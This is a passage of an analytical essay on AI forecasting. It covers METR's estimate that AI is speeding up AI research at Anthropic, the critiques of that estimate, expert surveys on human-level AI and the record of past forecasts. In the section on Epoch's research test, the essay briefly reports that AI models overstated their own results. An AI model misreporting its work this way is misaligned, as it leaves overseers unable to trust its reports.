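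This makes Davidson's condition harder to meet. When software quality doubles, AI labour also doubles, but with chips held fixed this raises research effort by a factor of only $2^{0.55}$, or about 1.46. Progress then accelerates only if $r$ is above $1/0.55$, or about 1.8. With $r = 1.5$, each doubling would take about 8% longer than the last, so the table's explosive column would instead show a gradual slowdown.

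Better algorithms can relax this limit by reducing the compute that experiments need, although a company must still test some ideas at close to full scale. The company can also buy more chips. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent \$433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly \$10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic also needs chips to train its models and serve customers, so not all of this went on experiments. Such growth can speed up research for several years, but it depends on investors and chip factories as well as on better software.

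### The dates from April 2025 to August 2026

In *AI 2027*, AI companies automate coding early in 2027 and the rest of AI research later that year. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians were later, though people often describe 2027 as the date they expected. For example, a forecaster could put 10% on dates before 2027, 20% on 2027, 12% on 2028 and 9% on 2029, with the rest spread over later decades. The forecaster's median would then be 2029, even though 2027 was the most likely year. Lifland's median was 2030 even for a superhuman coder.

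The group published a new model in December 2025 with later dates, mainly because its members had lowered their estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it fully automated coding. The table shows how two of them then revised their medians for the Automated Coder, the milestone for coding alone.

| Published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
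| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Less help expected from partly automated research |
| First quarter of 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New forecasts based on coding uplift and revenue |

In the first of its 2026 updates, AI Futures Project also moved its median forecasts for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. Its members were impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and by the popularity of coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had reached annualised revenue of more than \$2.5 billion nine months after its release.

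All three forecasters thought the Automated Coder might arrive almost immediately, but they disagreed more than their medians suggest about how late it could be. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by January 2027 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030. Lifland's dates for the same probabilities were June 2027 and October 2070. Those of the third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, were January 2027 and January 2050, with a median of January 2029.

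In early 2026 they estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and by August they had raised this estimate to 70–90%. Three months later, they decided that one important part of the scenario had been too slow.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

They changed their minds mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had given METR unusual access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models for the analysis.

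METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's own version of the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty varies, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic had also progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

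When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks. In the second case, the figure for Anthropic alone could still be right.

The unreleased models strengthen the evidence for a lasting change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos and otherwise ordinary progress. That interpretation is less plausible because the unreleased models continue the faster trend. METR dated each model by when most employees could use it, so delays before public release did not distort the trend.

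Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. They thought other factors had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest. They guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

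This last figure is hard to assess because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. Outsiders can debate the 1.9 using public benchmarks and the published analysis, but they can't check METR's main reasons for thinking AI was the cause. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work.

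Anthropic's view was close to METR's. Brinsa reports that in August the company publicly put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. A private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below twofold, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

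### From a 1.7-fold speedup to 2027

Lifland and colleagues turned METR's figures into an estimate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Simple arithmetic gives the same answer. Growth at 1.9 times the old rate is an excess of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72:

$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1.72$$

If the causes multiply instead of adding, a doubling of the overall rate gives an AI effect of $2^{0.8}$, or 1.74. The result is much more sensitive to METR's estimate of the acceleration than to this choice. If the causes add, an estimate of 1.3 gives an AI effect of 1.24, and an estimate of 3 gives 2.6. The estimate of 1.4 from all developers gives 1.32.

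A speedup of 1.7 was a surprise, because in August even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of one that large by November. The speedup put events about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on this measure. Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date of SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
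| Extend the growth in the speedups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speedup gained per point of ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Davidson, assuming software can accelerate by itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

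The straight-line forecasts assume no further acceleration, so the group's case for SAR in 2027 does not require an intelligence explosion beforehand. Anthropic may reach SAR that year if it keeps progressing at its recent pace.

The full model gives the earliest date because it includes further automation. It produces many possible futures from different assumptions, and the forecasters kept those that reached a 1.7-fold speedup by November 2026. When they also required a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May, the date moved later.

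One weakness of this way of updating is that very few of Kokotajlo's runs passed the filter, and those that did probably had unusually aggressive assumptions. If METR overestimated the speedup, the filter selected the wrong runs, and even if METR was right, the result suggests a mistake in the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for such mistakes but reached no firm conclusion.

The methods also rely on much of the same evidence. For example, the share of research done by AI comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Using ratings from its own models, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. METR's index and the staff surveys also come from Anthropic. Six similar dates from these methods are therefore much weaker evidence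 than six independent forecasts would be.

### How much faster the researchers are working

Doubling the overall rate of AI progress requires a far larger speedup in research labour, and Cotra (2026) worked out how much larger in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better algorithms and larger training runs. If training compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms must supply all of the extra progress. At Epoch AI's growth rates of 3.6-fold a year for training compute and threefold for algorithms, algorithms would have to improve about 3.2 times as fast as normal, measured in doublings, to double the overall rate. Cotra used a range of two to three for this multiple.

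Research labour has to rise by more than that, because experiments also need chips. Cotra assumed that labour and chips matter equally, so labour must increase by the square of the speedup in algorithms, or four- to ninefold. Fast progress also uses up the easiest ideas sooner. Allowing for this, she guessed that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times faster.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar answer in informal emoji polls on Slack, reporting that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR considered the polls very loose evidence. People may remember the tasks AI helped with most and forget those it hardly affected.

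Their output of code suggests a smaller figure. Thomas Kwa, who worked on METR's original time-horizon study, started from Anthropic's report that each contributor was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives a speedup of

$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

Kwa found that this changed little under different assumptions about how easily coding can replace other research. But AI may write more lines to do the same job, or write code that nobody would otherwise have written. His central estimate for coding agents alone was about 2.5. He thought researchers would have to work about 3.5 times faster to double the pace of research and development.

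That differs from Cotra's tenfold figure partly because Kwa was calculating the pace of research, and Cotra the pace of all progress, including the part that comes from larger training runs. If algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, Kwa's formula gives a labour speedup of 5.3 to 7.4 times. Most of the remaining difference could be because easy ideas run out.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli originally supported METR's conclusion with a similar calculation, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) found that a sevenfold labour speedup in Greenblatt's model would make software progress 2.9 times as fast, and that cutting the computing power for experiments by 91% would cancel the gain. If so, Anthropic would rather lose 91% of the chips it uses for experiments, or fire 98% of its researchers, than lose its best AI models. Tadepalli doubted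 that the researchers would agree.

OpenAI asked its own researchers how much of their team's computing power or headcount they would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of computing power or 40% of headcount. In Greenblatt's model, losing 30% of the chips slows progress by about 15%, and a labour speedup of only 1.3 times makes up for it. Tadepalli calculated that this would speed up overall progress by 10–12%, though he expected the true effect to be somewhat larger.

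The survey is useful evidence because it asks people what they would trade, which discourages exaggeration. But it measures only the gain over GPT-5.2, which already helped with coding. OpenAI's researchers may also get less from AI than Anthropic's do. The survey is a good reason to distrust the twelvefold figure, but it doesn't establish the right figure for Anthropic.

An experiment can avoid some of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each person spent up to eight hours speeding up a program that trains a model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup from the newer model alone. This is a large gain, but the task had a clear target and a quick way to measure success, and participants did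 not have to decide which problem to work on.

### Chips as a rival explanation

If AI has made researchers only two or three times faster, something else must explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli suggests computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train the final model, but not in the chips researchers use to test ideas. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the computing power for experiments relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

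Anthropic would have had good reason for such an increase. When AI helps researchers write code faster, they have more ideas ready to test, so extra chips become more valuable. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli calculated that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. If the share were exactly half, the AI effect would be about 1.45 instead of 1.7.

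A forecast should count the speedup from extra chips separately from the speedup from software, even if the company bought the chips because of AI and AI could be credited with both. The speedup from chips may stop growing sooner, because a company can't keep doubling its experiments relative to trend without buying or reallocating a great many chips, while software can improve the next model without more money.

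Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence that experiments aren't yet holding Anthropic back. But Anthropic redacted the details of METR's bottleneck analysis, so outsiders can't tell how well it dealt with Tadepalli's objection.

### Google DeepMind and Epoch's research test

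If AI had become decisive for research, it would probably be helping other leading companies too. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

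Tadepalli thought DeepMind's recent success made the report more important. DeepMind's new models had largely caught up with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, although many people believed these rivals had better AI to help with their research. He took this as evidence that such help was not yet critical. The evidence is only moderate, because a company that is behind can often copy methods that the leaders had to discover.

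DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The effect may have grown since October, or he may have been using the term loosely. The October report deserves more weight because it was backed by figures, but his remark makes DeepMind a less convincing counterexample.

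Epoch AI tested research judgement more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. Despite spending thousands of dollars on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' reports overstated these results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so they were not really inventing it.

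Kirgis and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* when they gave AI agents two research questions that people had already studied in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers.

These failures are compatible with METR's findings. Bot Mutiny notes that METR did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. A company can work much faster if people choose the experiments and AI writes the code. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. But SAR requires AI to also choose the ideas, so Epoch's test is a serious reason to doubt that a continuation of the recent speedup would lead directly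 to SAR.

Naam compared the task lengths in the *AI 2027* scenario with those of tasks AI completes inside companies. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's tasks were 111 times longer than those at OpenAI and 114 times longer than those at Google. If real task lengths doubled every 3.6 months, they would take about two years to reach the scenario's lengths. His data have the same weaknesses here as in his comparison with METR's time horizons, but only very large errors could account for the whole gap.

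*AI 2027* seems to have overestimated how long AI can work alone and underestimated how much it would speed up research. Both can be true if researchers divide their work into short tasks and check the results. Naam's data is therefore better evidence against the imminent replacement of researchers than against the speedup that METR measured.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects to equating automation with progress. He expects AI to take over every task that people can specify clearly, while people keep the hard-to-define work between tasks. He notes that software companies where AI writes nearly all the code still need engineers and release products only moderately faster. He also worries that researchers who all use the same models will end up with similar ideas. These are good reasons not to infer a speedup directly from the share of research that AI does. They are less persuasive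 against METR's estimate, which measures how fast the resulting models improved.

### From AI research to all cognitive work

Most of these disagreements concern SAR. The accuracy of the 1.9 figure, AI's share of it, the speed of researchers, the supply of chips for experiments and the failures in Epoch's test all affect when AI could replace a company's human researchers. They affect TED-AI only indirectly, by changing when work on it could speed up.

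Tadepalli's first objection is that METR's report contains no evidence about how hard it is to get from SAR to TED-AI. The AI Futures Model treats TED-AI as another milestone in AI research, so in the model an AI that is superhuman at research can reach it fairly quickly. People who expect TED-AI to take much longer often accept that AI might automate AI research soon, but they think progress would then have to wait for data from other fields, which better algorithms can't supply by themselves.

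If SAR arrives in September 2027, TED-AI must follow within about three months to arrive before 2028. Lifland and colleagues' 35–65% chance therefore depends on an early SAR or on extremely rapid progress afterwards. They can forecast SAR in 2027 by extending current trends, but to forecast TED-AI that year they must also assume a fast feedback loop. Davidson's condition and the limits on experiments therefore matter even more for TED-AI than for SAR.

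Feedback is also slower in much of the work TED-AI has to do. An AI researcher can often find out within hours whether a small experiment worked, while a company that restructures or a government that changes its pension system may need years to find out whether the decision was good. AI could learn from records of past decisions or practise in simulations, and a superhuman researcher might find ways to learn from far fewer examples. The gap between SAR and TED-AI could be short if those methods work. But if AI has to wait for new results from the world, making its research ten times faster would do little to shorten the wait.

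## Expert surveys and the record of past forecasts

Lifland and his co-authors based their dates on a detailed model of AI research. Most AI researchers have no such model, but AI Impacts has asked thousands of them for dates. In 2023, their combined answers implied a 50% chance that machines would do every task better than people by 2047. When the question was about jobs instead of tasks, the 50% date was 2116.

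Survey respondents don't have to say which trend they are extending or what level they think is enough, so readers can't check their reasoning as they can check Cotra's. Readers can still check how much the answers depend on how the question is worded, and how well similar people have predicted events that have since happened.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports the results for 2022 and 2023. The table gives the years in which the combined forecast reached 50%.

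| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023 AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people to take a survey for \$50 each, contacting everyone it could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. For the question on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covered every task, it told respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption", to ignore roles that require a human, such as jury service, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

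Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and averaged the curves:

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

Here $F_i(t)$ is the probability that respondent $i$ gives to HLMI by year $t$, and $n$ is the number of respondents. This average reaches 50% in 2047, which need not be the year by which half of the respondents expect HLMI. For example, if five people put the chance by 2047 at 95%, 90%, 40%, 20% and 5%, the average is 50%, but only two of them think HLMI is more likely than not by then.

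Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. The choice of curve matters most for distant dates. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead, usually 10, 20 and 50, whereas 2116 was 93 years ahead. If someone gives full automation a 10% chance within 20 years and a 25% chance within 50, a gamma curve through both points reaches 50% after about 113 years, while a log-normal curve through the same points takes about 138.

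The response rate was 15%, so people with strong views about AI may be overrepresented. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that this had much effect. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The clearest bias AI Impacts found would make the forecast dates too late, because people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than other respondents.

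According to the 2024 preprint of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, survey respondents also thought that a slower fall in the cost of computing would have held AI back more over the previous decade than a comparable reduction in funding, data, algorithmic progress or researchers' effort, though they considered all five factors important. They were divided on whether AI would set off an intelligence explosion. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty.

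### Thirteen years earlier in one year

The HLMI date moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years in the about 14 months before the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out during those 14 months. The 2023 survey's larger sample doesn't explain the change, because people who had published at the two original conferences answered much like everyone else.

Forecasts for particular abilities changed far less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. Most of these tasks were forecast to be less than ten years away, so they couldn't have moved 13 years earlier. Still, if the researchers had based their HLMI dates on the steps leading up to HLMI, we wouldn't expect a third of those steps to move later. The new date looks more like a change in their general impression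 of AI.

The forecast date for full automation of labour is even less stable. It moved later by 28 years between 2016 and 2022, then earlier by 48 years in 2023.

### Tasks and occupations

Full automation of labour means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The chance of full automation by any given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance of HLMI:

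$$P(\text{full automation by } t)\;\geq\;P(\text{HLMI by } t)$$

The respondents put full automation 69 years later. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar views about AI beforehand.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but the questions differed in other ways. Before the full-automation question, respondents were asked when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem harder. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue undisrupted. The preprint adds that some respondents may have considered physical work only when they read about occupations, or may have estimated when AI would be adopted, despite the instructions.

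A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Respondents asked to give a year for each probability put a 50% chance on HLMI within 17 years, by 2040, while those asked to give a probability for each year put it at 34 years, by 2057. The published 2047 combines the two groups with equal weight. Because AI Impacts used both versions in every survey, the drop from 2060 to 2047 is good evidence that opinion changed, but the year 2047 itself is much less reliable.

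Another result from the survey supports the earlier date. Researchers estimated how far their own field had advanced towards human level since they joined it. At that pace, the median field would reach human level in another 19 years, close to the 24 years forecast for HLMI and far from the 93 forecast for full automation. But HLMI requires even the slowest field to reach human level, so 19 years is probably too short an estimate for it.

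The preprint also reports which occupations respondents expected to be among the last that machines could take over. The largest group of answers, 91, named computer and mathematical work. Three years later, AI is strongest in those fields. AI researchers may have named them because people know the difficulties of their own jobs best.

### The panel's date of 2050

LEAP surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

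Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI, which the institute limits to non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065.

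People can easily misread 2050 as the year when the experts think AGI becomes more likely than not. It leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century. Half of 80% is 40%, so the chance by 2050 is only about 40%. The overall chance reaches one half when the conditional chance reaches

$$0.5/0.8 = 62.5\%$$

Linear interpolation between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065 gives a date of about 2057. This is approximate because the medians for different questions can come from different people.

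The question has other weaknesses. The dates include the time the panel takes to agree, and the institute's report defines AGI in two ways. The main text compares the system with the 90th percentile of professionals, while a footnote compares it with "the top human performance", which is much harder to beat.

An earlier question asked about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, beats every human software engineer, compresses years of research into days and develops new cures for cancer. One commenter argued that the institute had misreported the answers. The scenario is also hard to judge because it combines several achievements. AI might meet the software and research conditions by 2030 but not those for novels or cures, and forecasters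 would then have to decide which scenario came closest.

The panel's date is later than some other forecasts based on judgement. Grace and colleagues list a median of 2043 from Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, and a median from the forecasting website Metaculus that moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. These forecasters defined AGI differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

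### Forecasts that have come due

None of these dates for human-level AI has arrived, but the same people have also forecast nearer events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the panel predicted scores on a set of hard programming problems. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened.

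| Forecast | Forecaster | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | Most of the panel | 5.7% |
| 14% on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems in 2026 | Experts, late 2025 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Experts, April–May 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |
| \$90 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | \$100 billion by July 2026 |
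| 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd, August 2025 | 94% by September 2026 |
| 60% chance that AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | Experts, 2025 | Happened by November 2026 |

The outcome beat the forecast in every row except the time horizon, where it came within 10% with more than seven months to spare. The best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of December. That takes 1.2 doublings in 255 days, or one every 216 days, close to the 212-day doubling time of METR's original trend. The median expert was in effect extending that trend, although growth had been much faster since 2024. At one doubling every 105 days, the forecast would have been about eight hours.

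The same experts' median forecast was that AI would reach 80% success on tasks that take people eight hours in 2030, while the superforecasters' median was 2028. By November 2026, AI could complete tasks that take people about a working week with 50% success. If the task length at 80% success is still roughly a fifth of the length at 50%, it had already reached eight hours by then, though the comparison is only approximate because METR now uses a new set of tasks.

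The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems, each with a prize of \$1 million. Todd thinks AI probably solved one in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis settled the matter in November. A forecast of 60% that comes true isn't a mistake in itself. The surprise was how soon it happened. If the experts' 60% was spread evenly over the 15 years to 2040, the yearly chance $p$ satisfies

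$$(1-p)^{15}=0.4$$

which gives a $p$ of about 6%. The chance that it would happen by November 2026 was then about 7%. It was probably lower still, since most people would expect AI's chances to improve with time. Todd had given only 7% for the longer period to December 2027.

AI researchers' forecasts had been further off. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium problem, and 22 years to prove theorems that a top journal would publish. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median date for a Millennium-type problem was about 2054. AI solved one less than two years after that survey.

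A forecasting question on the same subject can stay open because of its wording. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and to have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, the median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. A mathematician guided the early work on the Riemann proof, so the proof might not qualify even after a journal publishes it.

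The programming result is weaker evidence than it looks. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, the typical error from chance is about 12 percentage points. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in all, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number AI had solved. But the institute had previously found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

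### Which forecasters did best

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimated that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

The group that expects faster progress can change, however. In late 2025 the institute found that when experts and superforecasters disagreed, the experts usually expected more progress. By the spring of 2026, superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than experts for AGI and clearly earlier ones for the eight-hour horizon. The superforecasters may have needed time to learn the subject.

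Todd explains two of the errors. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so Todd and many others chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On a logarithmic scale, doubling a score from 2% to 4% is the same distance as doubling it from 10% to 20%, so a model with a low score can be closer to a high score than it appears.

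Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's forecast of \$225 billion in 2026 revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out too high. The record therefore supports the criticism that forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do and how much customers would pay for it, but not how quickly it would change the economy.

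### Older predictions

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950, for their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*. More than a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. If they had been extending a trend towards a fixed level, the predicted wait should have shortened over the decades. It stayed at about twenty years, which suggests that many of them chose a period that felt near enough to matter but far enough away to be safe.

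Armstrong and Sotala also looked for evidence that people tend to predict AI will arrive just in time for them to live to see it, and found none. Their best-known result was that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's. AI Impacts later traced this result to a spreadsheet error, which Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged. Their data therefore don't show whether expertise helps.

The AI Impacts surveys look better on this measure. The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The first drop was close to the time that had passed between surveys, and the second was much larger.

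Kurzweil's record is a rarer kind of evidence because he made many dated predictions about technology in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct (86% combined), and only three wrong. Armstrong then asked volunteers to grade 172 statements about 2009 from the book. They marked a little over 40% as true or weakly true and about as many as false or weakly false.

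The gap is so wide partly because many of the predictions were vague. Kurzweil was right that computers would routinely connect wirelessly to a worldwide network, and wrong that people would dictate most of their text. But much of what he described existed in 2009 without being common, and a grader has to decide whether that counts. The volunteers had less reason than Kurzweil to be generous, so their grades are more reliable. Even 40% is respectable for detailed claims about technology ten years ahead, some of which few people expected in 1999.

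His predictions for 2019 did much worse. In a second grading that Armstrong organised, volunteers judged more than half of the 105 statements plainly false. One statement concerned the hardware on which his date for human-level AI depends. Kurzweil expected \$4,000 in 1999 money to buy $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second by 2019. At the price of the V100 graphics processor, it bought about 1/300 of that.

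His accuracy therefore fell as he looked further ahead, and most of his misses were things that hadn't happened yet. That is a reason to expect 2029 to be too early, but not a strong one, because most of the failed predictions concerned products that people had to buy and get used to, whereas human-level AI could exist before many people use it.

### What a short record can show

The recent record counts against the slowest forecasts. If AI kept progressing twice as fast as the panel's experts expected, the progress they expected between 2026 and 2050 would take 12 years instead of 24. But it is much harder to justify trusting whoever has forecast best so far.

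Many of the forecasts in Todd's comparison tested the same thing. Suppose one forecaster gave each of five signs of fast progress a 60% chance, another gave each a 30% chance, and all five happened. If the five were independent, the results would favour the first forecaster by a factor of $2^5$, or 32. If all five depended on whether the faster trend continued, the factor would be only 2. Scores in mathematics and programming, time horizons and revenue all rose largely because the same few models improved, so the true factor is probably much closer to 2.

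Some people will also have good records by luck. If 339 panel members each guessed whether five independent results would come out high or low, about 11 would get all five right.

Forecasters who are always optimistic also look skilled when progress is fast. Someone as confident as Simon was in 1965 would have scored well over the past 18 months. Company leaders are more likely to have real knowledge, since they see models before the public does. But that knowledge covers roughly the next year and is little help in predicting which obstacles will appear in 2032. They also have a commercial reason to sound optimistic.

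Short-term forecasts mostly test the recent slope of a trend, which forecasters can agree on even if they expect human-level AI at very different dates. If the time horizon doubles every 105 days, it will double about 76 times in the 22 years between 2028 and 2050, growing by a factor of roughly $10^{23}$. Nobody thinks the required time horizon is that uncertain, so someone who expects human-level AI in 2050 must believe that growth will slow or that human-level AI needs abilities the trend doesn't measure. Correct forecasts for 2026 provide little evidence for or against either belief.

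The same limit applies to surveys used to track a scenario. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses one such survey, which helps to track an "AI 2027 worldview". Surveys of this kind can show whether a scenario's early steps are on schedule, but not whether a surge in AI's abilities will follow.

Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no stock of resolved forecasts against which to calibrate new ones. Weather forecasters can compare thousands of predictions with the weather, but the first arrival of human-level AI will happen only once. Every forecast of it whose date has passed has failed, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because it would be equally true on the day before the first such machine appeared.
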